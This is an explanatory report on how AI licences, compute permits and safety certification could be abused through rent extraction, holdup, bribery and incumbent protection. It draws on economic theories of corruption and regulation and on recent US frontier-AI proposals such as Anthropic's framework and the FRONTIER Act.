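# Rent extraction risks in AI licensing and permitting

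## What are AI licences, compute permits and safety certificates, and why might they be abused?

Under AI licensing, a company needs official permission before it trains, releases or exports an artificial intelligence system. Governments have long licensed medicines, aircraft and radio stations this way, but AI licensing is new and patchy. The United States decides case by case whether Nvidia may sell China its H200 chips, which train and run AI models, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It has no such requirement for the models themselves. President Trump expressly declined to authorise one in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the order he signed on 2 June 2026. Several companies and members of Congress want the government to have at least the power to stop a frontier model, meaning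 a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a safe one, and the safe model's developer will offer a good deal to avoid that, whether money, a favour or a public show of loyalty. Companies that already hold permission may also come to like the rules because they keep competitors out. People who want AI licensing for safety therefore need to consider what else the power could be used to gain, while those who oppose it because of this risk need to explain how else to stop a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

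### The instruments and what they gate

A licence is official permission to train, release or export an AI system, and the law forbids developers from doing so without one. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecoms, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a licence "an act of exclusion". The holder also takes on duties, and if the agency can withdraw the licence, it keeps leverage over the holder long after approval. A permit works the same way but covers a single act or input, such as one training run or one shipment.

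The stage at which a developer needs approval matters a great deal. Refusing approval for training stops a model before it exists and before the developer has paid for the training run. By the time a developer seeks approval for release, it has spent the money and may already be using the model in-house. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover all of these stages. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

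A compute permit is permission to buy, export or use AI chips or large amounts of computing power. The H200 decisions are an example. Officials can grant a permit without examining any model, and the applicant is often a chipmaker or data-centre owner with no model of its own. Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical goods. Refusing a single permit can hold back every developer who was going to use the chips.

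Safety certification is a finding, by an official or authorised private body, that a system meets a stated safety standard. A certificate restricts market access only if a law, buyer or insurer requires it. Wheeler's example of a product standard is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal, although nobody needed a licence to make toys. For AI, evaluators outside the developer would test models or review the developer's safety claims. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, suggests in its Advanced AI Framework that governments explore licensing the evaluators as well. This would create a second licensing system within certification, with its own applicants and opportunities for favours.

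Many of the current proposals are strictly speaking vetoes, which let an activity go ahead unless an official blocks it, whereas a licence requires official approval first. This makes a large difference to the risk of abuse, because an official who wants something from a licence applicant need only delay the application, while an official with a veto has to act, and usually has to give a reason.

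### The case for approval before release

A developer and its customers can make a deal that suits them both but endangers other people. If a model helps someone start an epidemic or attack a hospital's computers, most of the victims will never have used it, so the developer has too little reason to spend on their safety. Lawsuits help somewhat, but a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, and the victims may struggle to show which model contributed.

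Customers will not supply the missing pressure on developers to make their models safe. They can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would give useful help to a determined bioweapon maker or whether the developer's safeguards hold against a skilled attacker. A developer that spends heavily on safety therefore gains few sales from it.

Some damage also cannot be undone. Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a developer has published them or a thief has taken them. Anthropic would confine its proposed rules to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. It picks these because it considers the potential harm severe, "difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive,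 Dario Amodei, likens frontier models to aeroplanes and argues that they should pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail.

Amodei also gives the best reasons for hesitation. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. So Anthropic at first backed only disclosure laws. Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. This is good evidence about cyber risk, but Amodei is more tentative about biology and loss of control, writing that those risks may follow soon.

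Even a real danger can be hard to test for. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. This weakens the case for prior approval. It also gives officials discretion, the freedom to decide a case without a rule that fixes the answer. A developer then has no accepted test score to point to, and an official can much more easily disguise an improper demand as a judgement call.

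Wheeler adds that licensing the largest models would not control the smaller ones that anyone can download and modify, which he compares to pirate radio. Instead of requiring licences, he would set standards of behaviour for all AI providers and have a new agency enforce them.

### Four kinds of abuse

Economists define rent as income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Permission to sell a frontier model can earn its holder a lot of rent, particularly if few competitors have permission too. The abuses differ in who gets that rent and in how they affect safety.

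Rent extraction occurs when officials obtain payments or favours by threatening to impose a loss or withhold a permission. Suppose a model has passed every required test, but its developer still has no licence. An aide to the minister mentions that a new data centre would be welcome in a certain district, and that the chief executive's recent criticism of the government was unhelpful. The official or the governing party benefits at the developer's expense, and customers wait longer for the model. These demands do not change how safe the model is, which is one reason outsiders may notice nothing wrong when it eventually goes on sale.

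Holdup means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a training run under an agency's published rules, and the agency then demands 15% of the model's revenue as a condition of release. The developer cannot recover the $2 billion by refusing, so it will accept almost any terms that are better than scrapping the model. The treasury gains at the investors' expense. Users lose later too, because future investors expect the same treatment and invest less. A private evaluator could do the same by tripling its fee a week before launch, if no other evaluator could issue the certificate in time. When an official backs such a demand with a threat to refuse permission, the holdup is also rent extraction.

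A developer that bribes an official typically gets something it should not have. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons, and the examiner records a pass because the developer has promised them a well-paid job. The developer and the examiner both gain, but the public bears a risk it doesn't know about, and competitors who took the test honestly lose sales. Bribery overlaps with extraction when an official demands cash for a permit the applicant deserves. The payment is still a bribe, but the developer is closer to a victim than an accomplice, and no unsafe model is approved.

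Incumbent protection consists of rules that shield established firms by making it more expensive for rivals to enter the market or grow. It need not involve paying an official or breaking the law. For example, if a compulsory audit costs $20 million per model, whoever trains it, a company with tens of billions in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up may have to give up a year's hiring. Established firms gain, while would-be entrants lose, as do customers who face higher prices and less choice. Private spending to win such favours from government is called rent seeking.

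If the favours become a habit, the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation is made or applied to serve the industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Wheeler says he saw this happen with radio spectrum, where the industry eroded conditions meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices. Khan sees a similar danger in an AI agency that keeps revising its own standards, because it would remain "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party".

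An abused regime can be too strict, too lax, or both at once. Suppose that eight of ten models are safe and two are dangerous. An honest and competent agency approves the eight safe ones. A corrupt agency rejects two safe models whose developers would not pay and approves the two dangerous ones whose developers did. It has the same approval rate as the honest agency, despite making four mistakes. A tougher standard on paper would not help much here, because it would give the official more to sell.

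### Proposals and rules since 2023

In the United States, AI licensing went from a request at a Senate hearing to bills in Congress in about three years.

| Date | Proposal or rule | What the government could do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, calls for a licensing agency | Grant and withdraw licences | Brookings |
| 2025 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Enforce disclosure | Amodei |
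| 2 June 2026 | President Trump's order | Examine models that developers volunteer | The White House |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint | Test models before release, with no power to block | Khan |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's framework | Block or deter unsafe deployment | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Suspend a model for a limited time | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |

Altman proposed full licensing, by an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. California and New York enacted much milder laws. They require developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks, but developers do not need anyone's approval to release a model.

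The June order also stops short of requiring a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator. The order provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability and a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Companies may not feel free to decline, even though the law lets them.

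Anthropic's framework would create a power to stop models, which would apply to developers that meet two conditions. They must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, and they must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips running at full speed, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁵.

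A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns $100 million and spends $600 million on research would not be covered, because it falls below the financial threshold. This spares new entrants the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt a dangerous model made by a small enough company. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests eventually basing the threshold on capabilities. It also wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. That is sensible for a technology moving this fast, but each review is another opportunity to lobby over which companies are covered.

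The FRONTIER Act sets its basic threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It would require continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier only from developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI-related development spending over 36 months. Khan worries that audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint work as a "tollbooth" for a start-up crossing into the frontier tier. That concern applies to any scheme of this type, though a high threshold means start-ups face these requirements later. OpenAI and Anthropic have a stake in the outcome, since each is an established developer proposing rules for its own industry.

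Congress appears to have enacted none of this by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's disclosure duties, independent verification bodies and three-year limit on state laws. The two representatives followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senate negotiators meanwhile discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Those talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before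 the November election.

Legislation on chips has moved faster. In November, lawmakers quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) expected Congress to tighten the rules, and in early December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. A flat ban would leave officials little to bargain over, but they still have plenty of room to bargain over the H200 because Washington handles it case by case.

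## How can the power to refuse a permit be turned into money or favours?

An official can profit from the power to refuse permits without ever using it. The firm pays because a refusal would cost it more, the official approves the permit, and the file looks the same as in an honest case. *Economic Analysis of Corruption* (Aidt, 2003) gives three conditions for corruption to arise and last: officials have discretion, there are rents for them to take or create, and weak institutions leave them with a reason to do so. Licensing frontier models would probably meet the first two from the start, since there is no agreed test for some of the models' dangers and the models can earn a great deal. Most of the theory is about beer, import licences and roadblocks, but it applies fairly well to AI.

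### Paying for a law that never passes

Suppose a brewer has sales of $300 million a year and spends $200 million on barley, wages and other running costs. The other $100 million is quasi-rent, the return on breweries it has already built. A legislator proposes a tax that would cut this to $60 million a year, so the brewer would gain by paying anything less than $40 million a year to stop it. Say it gives $15 million to the campaigns of the legislators who matter. The bill dies in committee, leaving no record in the statute book, and the brewer keeps $85 million. The $15 million goes to the campaigns, whereas the tax would have gone to the treasury.

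Fred McChesney, an American scholar of law and economics, set out the rent extraction argument in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) and the book *Money for Nothing* (1997). *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (2002) uses the example of a $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. A brewer's quasi-rents, meaning its revenue above running costs, are a good target because the brewer will keep brewing as long as sales cover those costs. But it will not build another brewery if it expects politicians to take the return.

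In older work on rent seeking, firms pay to get something extra, whereas the brewer pays to keep what it has. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that the cost of a tariff or a monopoly includes whatever firms spend to obtain it. Anne Krueger, who gave rent seeking its name in 1974, studied import licences in India and Turkey, where firms might build factory capacity they did not need because it entitled them to more licences. Companies in George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture also pay to get something extra. *Money for Nothing*, the Virginia Institute's commentary on the book, compares rent seeking to bribery and rent extraction to extortion.

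A company's donation looks the same in the public record whether it is buying a favour or protection. McChesney concludes that limits on donations could do harm, because a firm that cannot pay will suffer the threatened tax or price control instead. He has a point about threats that have already been made, but he gives too little weight to the fact that politicians also learn from each payment that threats bring in money.

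American politicians call bills of this sort "milker bills", "juice bills" or, in Illinois, "fetcher bills", because they fetch contributions from their opponents. The person who proposes the bill need not be the one who profits. Representative Jim Leach of Iowa may have been sincere when he introduced a bill in 1987 to reduce speculation in financial futures, but an Illinois colleague told him it was shaping up as a fetcher. One of the first to defend Chicago's traders was an Illinois representative who had received $24,500 from the futures industry's political committees.

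Officials can collect money without making an explicit threat. McChesney's 1987 article cites a 1985 newspaper report on a coalition that brewers and wholesalers had formed to prevent higher beer taxes, although nobody was seriously proposing any. Members of the tax-writing committees attended its monthly meetings and collected $2,000 appearance fees.

Statistical evidence is harder to interpret. In 1975 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to begin writing a rule on used-car warranties, and in 1982 Congress vetoed the result. Of the 251 legislators who backed the veto and ran again that year, 89% received money from the car dealers' association, averaging over $2,300. Only 22% of the 125 who had opposed it received any, and they averaged about $1,000. In McChesney's view, Congress let an agency impose a cost and then sold relief from it.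 The figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if the dealers were simply rewarding legislators who already supported them.

*Money for Nothing* also examines the share prices of drug companies, which fell when President Clinton's health plan threatened to control their prices. *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, Sidak's (1998) review of the book, reports that the companies had not regained the lost value even after the plan collapsed and the Republicans won Congress in November 1994. McChesney interprets the remaining loss as the cost of buying off the threat. Investors may also have expected price controls to return, which would depress the shares even if no one had paid anything.

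Permits make this kind of pressure easier because a licensing official has only to leave an application unanswered, while a legislator needs a majority to impose a tax. McChesney writes that licences give politicians an opportunity to demand a cut. His examples include Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana who took payments for riverboat casino licences. He also quotes Adam Smith, who thought the English crown had kept its power to charter corporations mainly to extort money, since it readily granted a charter to anyone who paid.

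Politicians can demand favours instead of money, and favours are harder to trace. McChesney expects a cap on donations to push firms towards endorsements, promises to keep a plant open in a politician's district, or silence about a bill they would normally oppose. An AI developer can offer all of these and others, such as cheap access for government departments or a change in how its model answers questions about the president.

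### Why a firm might refuse to pay

Sidak likes the theory but asks why firms don't "just say no". A politician who threatens a tax may not have the votes for it, and a regulator may lose in court. If the brewer thinks the tax has a one in four chance of passing and surviving a legal challenge, its expected loss is $10 million a year rather than $40 million. If fighting the tax would cost another $2 million, the brewer will pay at most $12 million to remove the threat. This may explain why politicians seem to collect so little compared with what they could destroy, which puzzled McChesney.

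Sidak cites the local telephone companies as an example of successful resistance. In 1996 the FCC set the prices at which they had to rent parts of their networks to competitors. The companies went to court instead of bargaining, and an appeals court suspended the rules and then struck them down. In 1999, however, the Supreme Court restored the FCC's authority over those prices, which weakens the example.

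Courts would be even less useful to an AI developer waiting for a licence. A firm can carry on as before when a court suspends a harmful rule, but suspending a refusal still leaves the developer without a licence, and its model ages while it waits. Judges are much more willing to order an agency to decide than to order it to approve. Sidak also notes that few cases of successful extraction reach the courts, because a firm that has paid and received what it wanted has no reason to sue.

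An official may also have to carry out a threat occasionally to be believed. Refusing a popular model for no good reason would annoy its users and bring awkward questions from the press. But an official with many applicants may need to refuse only one, because the rest will hear about it.

The firm has to trust the official too. It cannot sue an official who takes its money and then breaks the bargain, so only the prospect of future payments keeps the official to it. Suppose an official with four years left in office collects $15 million a year from a firm. Demanding a second payment this year would bring in an extra $15 million, but if the firm then stops paying, the official loses $45 million over the other three years. The official therefore does better to keep the bargain until the last year in office, when there are no future payments to lose.

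An official's successor has less reason to honour a bargain the official made with a firm. McChesney's 1987 article cites earlier work making this point about newly elected legislators and presidents, and it is a serious problem for any firm whose licence comes up for renewal after an election. McChesney considers long-lasting bargains efficient because they let firms plan. Sidak replies that they could also make elected officials harder to remove, since firms would want to keep the politicians they have already paid. The need for trust therefore limits extraction, but less when the firm deals with a party or agency that expects to last for decades.

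### One official or several

Adding a second and third approval can make corruption worse, even though it may look like a safeguard against a corrupt official. Shleifer and Vishny (1993) treat a bribe as a price and the official as a monopolist who sets it to make the most money. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* gives the general version of their result.

In a simple model, many projects each need a permit. The permit's value varies across applicants, spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 could stand for $100 million. Officials cannot tell which applicants value it most, so they charge everyone the same. If the total price is P, only the applicants who value the permit at more than P go ahead, which is a share 1 − P of all applicants.

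A single official collects P from each project that proceeds, or P(1 − P) in total, which is greatest when P is 1/2. The official therefore charges $50 million, and half the projects are abandoned, even though each would have been worth something to its owner.

Now suppose each project needs approval from n officials who set their bribes separately. If one official charges p and the others together charge R, a share 1 − R − p of projects proceeds. An official who raises the price slightly collects the increase from every project that still proceeds, but loses p on each one that drops out. The gain and the loss balance when p = 1 − R − p. Each official's price therefore equals the share of projects that proceed, so they all charge the same price. That share is then 1 − np, so p = 1 − np, which gives p = 1/(n + 1).

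| Officials who must all approve | Bribe to each | Total price | Share of projects that proceed | Total takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/36 |

With three officials, the total price rises from $50 million to $75 million and only a quarter of the projects go ahead. The officials also collect less in total than a single official would. An official who raises the price drives away applicants who would have paid the other two, and has no reason to care about the income those two lose. If the three agreed to charge $50 million in total and split it equally, each would collect a third more and twice as many projects would go ahead. Olken introduces the idea by suggesting that corruption was more efficient in Communist Russia than afterwards, because someone at the top could stop officials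 from overcharging in this way.

The result reverses when any one of the officials can issue the whole permit. If they compete on price, they undercut each other until the bribe disappears. If three officials instead compete by choosing how many permits to issue, the total price is 1/4 and three quarters of the projects proceed, compared with a total price of 3/4 and one quarter of the projects when all three must approve.

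A developer might need three separate agencies to approve a data centre, a model's release and its sale abroad. If all three agencies are corrupt, merging them into one would probably reduce the damage to honest applicants. But if even one is honest and competent, it may be the only one that stops a dangerous model. The calculation that favours merging leaves out this safeguard because it treats every project as harmless.

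### What the bribe buys

Shleifer and Vishny distinguish bribes paid on top of the official fee from bribes that replace it. Suppose a licence costs $1 million. One official passes the $1 million on to the treasury but demands another $3 million as a bribe. The applicant pays $4 million and would like the official to be caught. Another official takes a $600,000 bribe and records that no fee was due. The applicant saves $400,000, the official gains $600,000, and both want to keep the bribe secret. Olken points out that this shared interest sustains the second kind of corruption.

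For an AI developer, the permit fee would usually matter much less than the safety work. If proper safeguards and testing cost $50 million and take three months, a developer might pay $5 million for a false pass. Competition between officials is then harmful, because the undercutting that protects an honest applicant from extortion would also make false passes cheaper. Private evaluators competing for customers could also be tempted to sell false passes.

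Competition between developers can also favour those that bribe. Basu's *When Competition Corrupts* considers firms that save money by bribing their way out of installing legally required environmental safeguards. Once the market is competitive enough, their lower costs drive honest firms out. An AI developer that bribes its way out of months of testing saves time as well as money, so the pressure on its honest rivals could be stronger.

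### Red tape and the case for grease

An official can also create delay and sell relief from it. In *A Theory of Misgovernance*, Banerjee (1997) shows that even a well-meaning government can end up with some pointless procedure. In his model, the government has a limited number of places, such as hospital beds or import licences, and wants to give them to those who would benefit most. The official who allocates them cannot tell who that is, and some applicants cannot pay what a place is worth to them.

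Suppose a permit is worth $10 million to one applicant and $4 million to another, but neither can raise more than $3 million. Price cannot separate them, because both will pay $3 million. If they must also complete paperwork that wastes $2 million worth of each applicant's time but uses none of their cash, the second applicant would end up $1 million worse off and withdraws, while the first still gains $5 million. The permit then goes to the applicant who values it more, even though nobody learns anything from the paperwork itself.

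An official can impose another month of paperwork with little effort. The government cares about who gets the permits, but the official cares about money and will impose more red tape than is needed to sort applicants if it helps bring in money. In Banerjee's model, a government interested only in money would use less red tape and would have no reason to forbid the official from charging. There would be no red tape at all if the government and its officials both cared about the public, because red tape comes from well-meaning governments trying to control selfish officials.

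Making developers wait for a permit would do little to separate safe AI models from dangerous ones, because the developer of a dangerous model may be just as willing to wait. A useful procedure has to reveal something about the model. In *Corruption*, Banerjee, Mullainathan and Hanna (2012) describe such a procedure, using the example of a driving test. Qualified applicants can always pass, while unqualified ones are more likely to fail the longer the test lasts. An AI evaluation would be less reliable, because a safe model might fail by mistake.

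Longer tests are better at catching bad applicants, but they also give officials more delay that they can offer to shorten for a bribe. Guriev's *Red Tape and Corruption* studies officials who extort bribes for reducing red tape that has a real purpose. If a hidden danger takes four weeks to find and an official offers to finish the evaluation in one week for a payment, a developer with a safe model avoids an unnecessary wait, but a developer with an unsafe model gets a much better chance of passing.

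Giving officials more freedom would not solve the problem either. Banerjee and colleagues define corruption as breaking a rule for private gain, so a government could abolish corruption by abolishing the rules. Officials could then sell hospital beds legally, and many beds would go to people who could pay but did not need them. Under strict rules, some officials will take bribes, but honest ones will give the beds to the patients who need them. The same problem is more dangerous in AI licensing, because the developer willing to pay most for approval may have the model that regulators have most reason to refuse.

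Some economists have defended bribes as "grease" for a slow bureaucracy. Aidt recounts Nathaniel Leff's 1964 comparison of Chile and Brazil, which both froze food prices during high inflation in the early 1960s. Food production stagnated in Chile, where officials enforced the freeze, but rose in Brazil, where corrupt officials sabotaged it.

Francis Lui's 1985 model treats bribes as bids for places in a queue for licences. Suppose two developers need reviews that take ten days each. The first in line loses $1 million for each day until its review is finished, and the second loses $10 million. Serving them in order costs the first developer $10 million and the second, which waits twenty days, $200 million, for a total of $210 million. Swapping them costs the first $20 million and the second $100 million, for a total of $120 million. If the official serves the highest bidder first, the swap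 happens without anyone having to know who is in a hurry. In Lui's model the official does not want to slow the queue, because fewer people would join it and total bribes would fall.

Aidt raises several objections. The result about slowing the queue depends on exactly how the queue works. Keeping bribes secret uses resources, the parties cannot enforce their deal in court, and money that goes to an official cannot pay for public services or lower taxes. His main objection is that Leff and Lui take the bad rules as given, when corrupt politicians may have introduced or kept them because they bring in bribes.

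The queue argument is still right that urgent applicants should be able to go first. A published fee for faster service allows this without corruption, as Banerjee and colleagues note of passports in the United States. A licensing agency could openly sell faster reviews and spend the money on more reviewers, as long as the test stayed the same.

### Holdup after the training run

A developer is most vulnerable to a demand for money or favours after it has trained the model. Oliver Williamson, and separately Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, developed the theory of holdup in the 1970s, partly to explain why companies sometimes buy their suppliers instead of contracting with them. Once a supplier has built a machine that is useful to only one customer, that customer can cut the price, and the supplier will accept as long as the new price is more than it could earn from the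 machine's next-best use.

Suppose training a model costs $2 billion and releasing it will bring in $3.5 billion after all other expenses, for a profit of $1.5 billion. Once training is finished, the developer can't recover the $2 billion, and the entire $3.5 billion depends on the permit. An official who can take half of that $3.5 billion leaves the developer with $1.75 billion, which is $250 million less than it spent on training.

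A developer caught by surprise would still pay, but one that expects the demand will not train the model, and the official will get nothing. If the two had bargained before training, they would have split only the $1.5 billion profit, at $750 million each, and the developer would have trained the model. The official is equally greedy in both cases, but the later demand also takes a share of the money spent on training.

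With these figures, the developer can afford to give up at most three sevenths of the release value, or about 43%. Holdup does not stop every model, since one worth $5 billion would still be worth developing if the official took half, or $2.5 billion.

A developer can lose more when it needs several approvals in a row. Olken describes truck drivers who bargain at one checkpoint after another, where each officer can take a fixed share of what the driver still stands to gain from completing the trip. If that share is half, the officer at the last checkpoint takes half the value of the trip. The officer before that can take only a quarter, because the driver already expects to lose half further on. If the developer needed two approvals after training the model, the last official would likewise take $1.75 billion and the first $875 million, leaving the developer with $875 million. It would recover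 its $2 billion only if each official's share were no more than about 24%.

Private companies can protect themselves from holdup by signing long-term contracts or acquiring the other party. An AI developer cannot acquire its regulator, and one government can seldom bind the next. Approval before training helps only if it also settles the terms of release. Otherwise, officials can demand money or favours before training and again before release.

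AI models also lose value quickly as competitors release better ones. If the model in the example loses 10% of its remaining value every month, it will be worth only about $1.86 billion after six months. The developer would pay up to $1.64 billion to avoid that delay, even if it were certain of eventual approval. The official never has to mention refusal and can call the delay a careful review. Delay also reduces the official's gain if the official wants a share of revenue, but it harms only the developer if the official wants something that keeps its value, such as a factory or a public endorsement.

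A developer is less exposed to extraction if it has an alternative to getting the permit. Suppose it could earn $1 billion by using the model in-house or selling it only abroad. The official then controls only the other $2.5 billion, and taking half of that leaves the developer with $2.25 billion. This covers the training cost, so the model goes ahead. McChesney's politicians look for capital that cannot move, which fits a data centre better than a file of model weights. But an export permit may still apply after a company moves its offices, and a developer that can move to escape extraction can also move to escape a safety test.

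Size and political connections can also both protect a company and make it a target. A rich company can afford lobbyists and lawsuits, and has friends in the legislature who can make trouble for an official who refuses it a permit. But McChesney notes that organising also makes an interest group easier to extract money from. A politician cannot collect a few cents from each of millions of scattered gun owners, but can deal with the National Rifle Association, which has already collected the money. A start-up with no revenue is hardly worth the trouble, but frontier developers are close to ideal targets because there are only a handful of them, everyone knows who runs them, and each has a great deal to lose.

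A government that depends on a developer's models, for instance to defend its own computer networks, will also hesitate to refuse that developer a permit. This protects the developer from improper demands, but it may also let the developer resist a safety condition it should have accepted.

### Telling a safety condition from a demand

Honest agencies often attach conditions to their approvals, and some of those conditions are expensive, so cost alone does not show that anything is wrong. More useful questions are whether the condition reduces the risk that the law is meant to address, whether the developer could have known about it before investing, whether similar firms face the same terms, and who benefits.

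| Condition for release | Reduces the stated risk? | Known before training? | Same for similar firms? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from helping users make pathogens | Yes | Yes, if the rules describe the test | Yes | The public |
| Pay a published fee that covers the cost of testing | It pays for the test | Yes | Yes | The agency, at cost |
| Fix a danger that researchers discovered last week | Yes | No | Yes | The public |
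| Give the treasury 15% of revenue | No | No | No | Taxpayers |
| Build a data centre in the minister's district | No | No | No | The minister and local firms |

One unfavourable decision does not prove extraction. The agency could not have warned the developer in advance about a danger that researchers found last week, and delaying the fix to keep the rules predictable would be foolish. But the agency can publish how it will handle new dangers and apply the same procedure to every model that has the problem. Models should be treated as similar only if their risks are similar, so a model that can design viruses should face stricter terms than one that can't, whatever their developers think of the government.

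A payment to the treasury is harder to judge than a bribe, because the public gets the money. One example is Nvidia's bargain with the US government, which sought a share of the revenue from the company's chip sales to China. A fee could be reasonable if it covered the cost of inspections or compensated people for a risk they bear. But paying the government part of the price does not make a chip or model safer if it is too dangerous to sell. If an official drops a safety objection in return for revenue, either the objection was weak or the government has sold an exception to its own standard.

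A clever official can make a demand seem justified on most of these questions, for example by requiring a safety audit that only a friend's company is qualified to perform. Asking who benefits would probably expose that scheme. The questions are less useful against incumbent protection, because a costly audit that reduces a real risk can seem justified on all of them and still favour the companies that can easily afford it.

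## When does licensing protect established AI companies?

An AI licence can keep competitors out even when every official is honest. Tests, paperwork and lawyers cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and the large developer can more easily survive a long wait for approval. Established companies may therefore welcome a strict rule. They may also prefer a weak rule or none, and many have paid lobbyists to get that. A remedy for either problem, barriers to entry or weak rules, can make the other worse. For example, exempting more companies from licensing makes it easier to enter the market but leaves more models untested.

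### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In his 1971 theory of regulatory capture, George Stigler proposed that companies often seek regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation is in general "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can offer an industry subsidies, fixed prices or limits on substitute products, but Stigler expected established firms to care a great deal about keeping new ones out, because new firms would soon enter and share any subsidy.

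Small groups with a lot at stake usually win contests over licensing rules. Suppose a rule raises the profits of five AI companies by $200 million each and costs 200 million users $10 each. The users lose $2 billion in total, twice what the companies gain. But each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any user will spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save $10.

One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned more lorries, and where rail freight travelled too far for lorries to compete. This fits his theory, although a state with many farm lorries may have had good reasons to allow heavier ones.

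Sam Peltzman's 1976 model explains why companies rarely get everything they want. A politician needs votes from customers as well as support from the industry, and a higher price gains industry support but loses votes. In a simplified version, suppose serving another customer costs nothing, and the most that customers will pay for a subscription varies evenly from $0 to $60 a month. At price p, a share 1 − p/60 of them subscribe. For each potential subscriber, raising the price by a dollar costs customers 1 − p/60 dollars but raises profit by only 1 − p/30 dollars, because some subscribers leave.

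If a politician values a dollar of profit as much as w dollars in customers' pockets, the politician's preferred price satisfies w(1 − p/30) = 1 − p/60, so p = 60(w − 1)/(2w − 1). A politician who weighs both sides equally would choose a price of zero. The price rises to $20 if profit counts double and to about $27 if it counts five times as much, still below the $30 a monopolist would charge.

A scandal that draws customers' attention lowers w, so the industry gets less. The model also suggests a political reason for exempting small companies from a licensing bill, since start-ups that pay nothing have less reason to campaign against it. But Stigler and Peltzman focused mainly on transfers of money between companies and customers. An AI licence is meant to protect people who may be neither, so the public does not necessarily lose when the industry gains from a rule.

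### Gaining from a cost that everyone pays

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that this happens when the rule hurts rivals enough to push up the market price by more than it adds to the company's own cost per customer. The company can gain without first selling at a loss, as it would in a price war, and without forcing rivals to close. Oliver Williamson described a possible case in 1968, in which large, mechanised American coal mines could gain from an industry-wide wage increase because it raised costs more at small mines that relied on labour.

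Suppose an AI licence costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 50 cents per subscriber for a company with 100 million subscribers, but $25 per subscriber for a rival with two million. If the rival has to raise its prices or close, the large company may be able to charge each subscriber $1 a year more without losing anyone. It would then collect another $100 million a year and gain $50 million after paying for the licence. If it can raise the price by only 30 cents, the rule leaves it $20 million worse off.

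The outcome depends on whether small rivals were holding the price down. If the large company's main competitors are just as big, they also pay about 50 cents per subscriber, and competition between them may keep the price from rising more than that. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, reports research in which the technological lead passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. A costly licence would give the leaders little advantage over one another, but it could hold back some of those ten.

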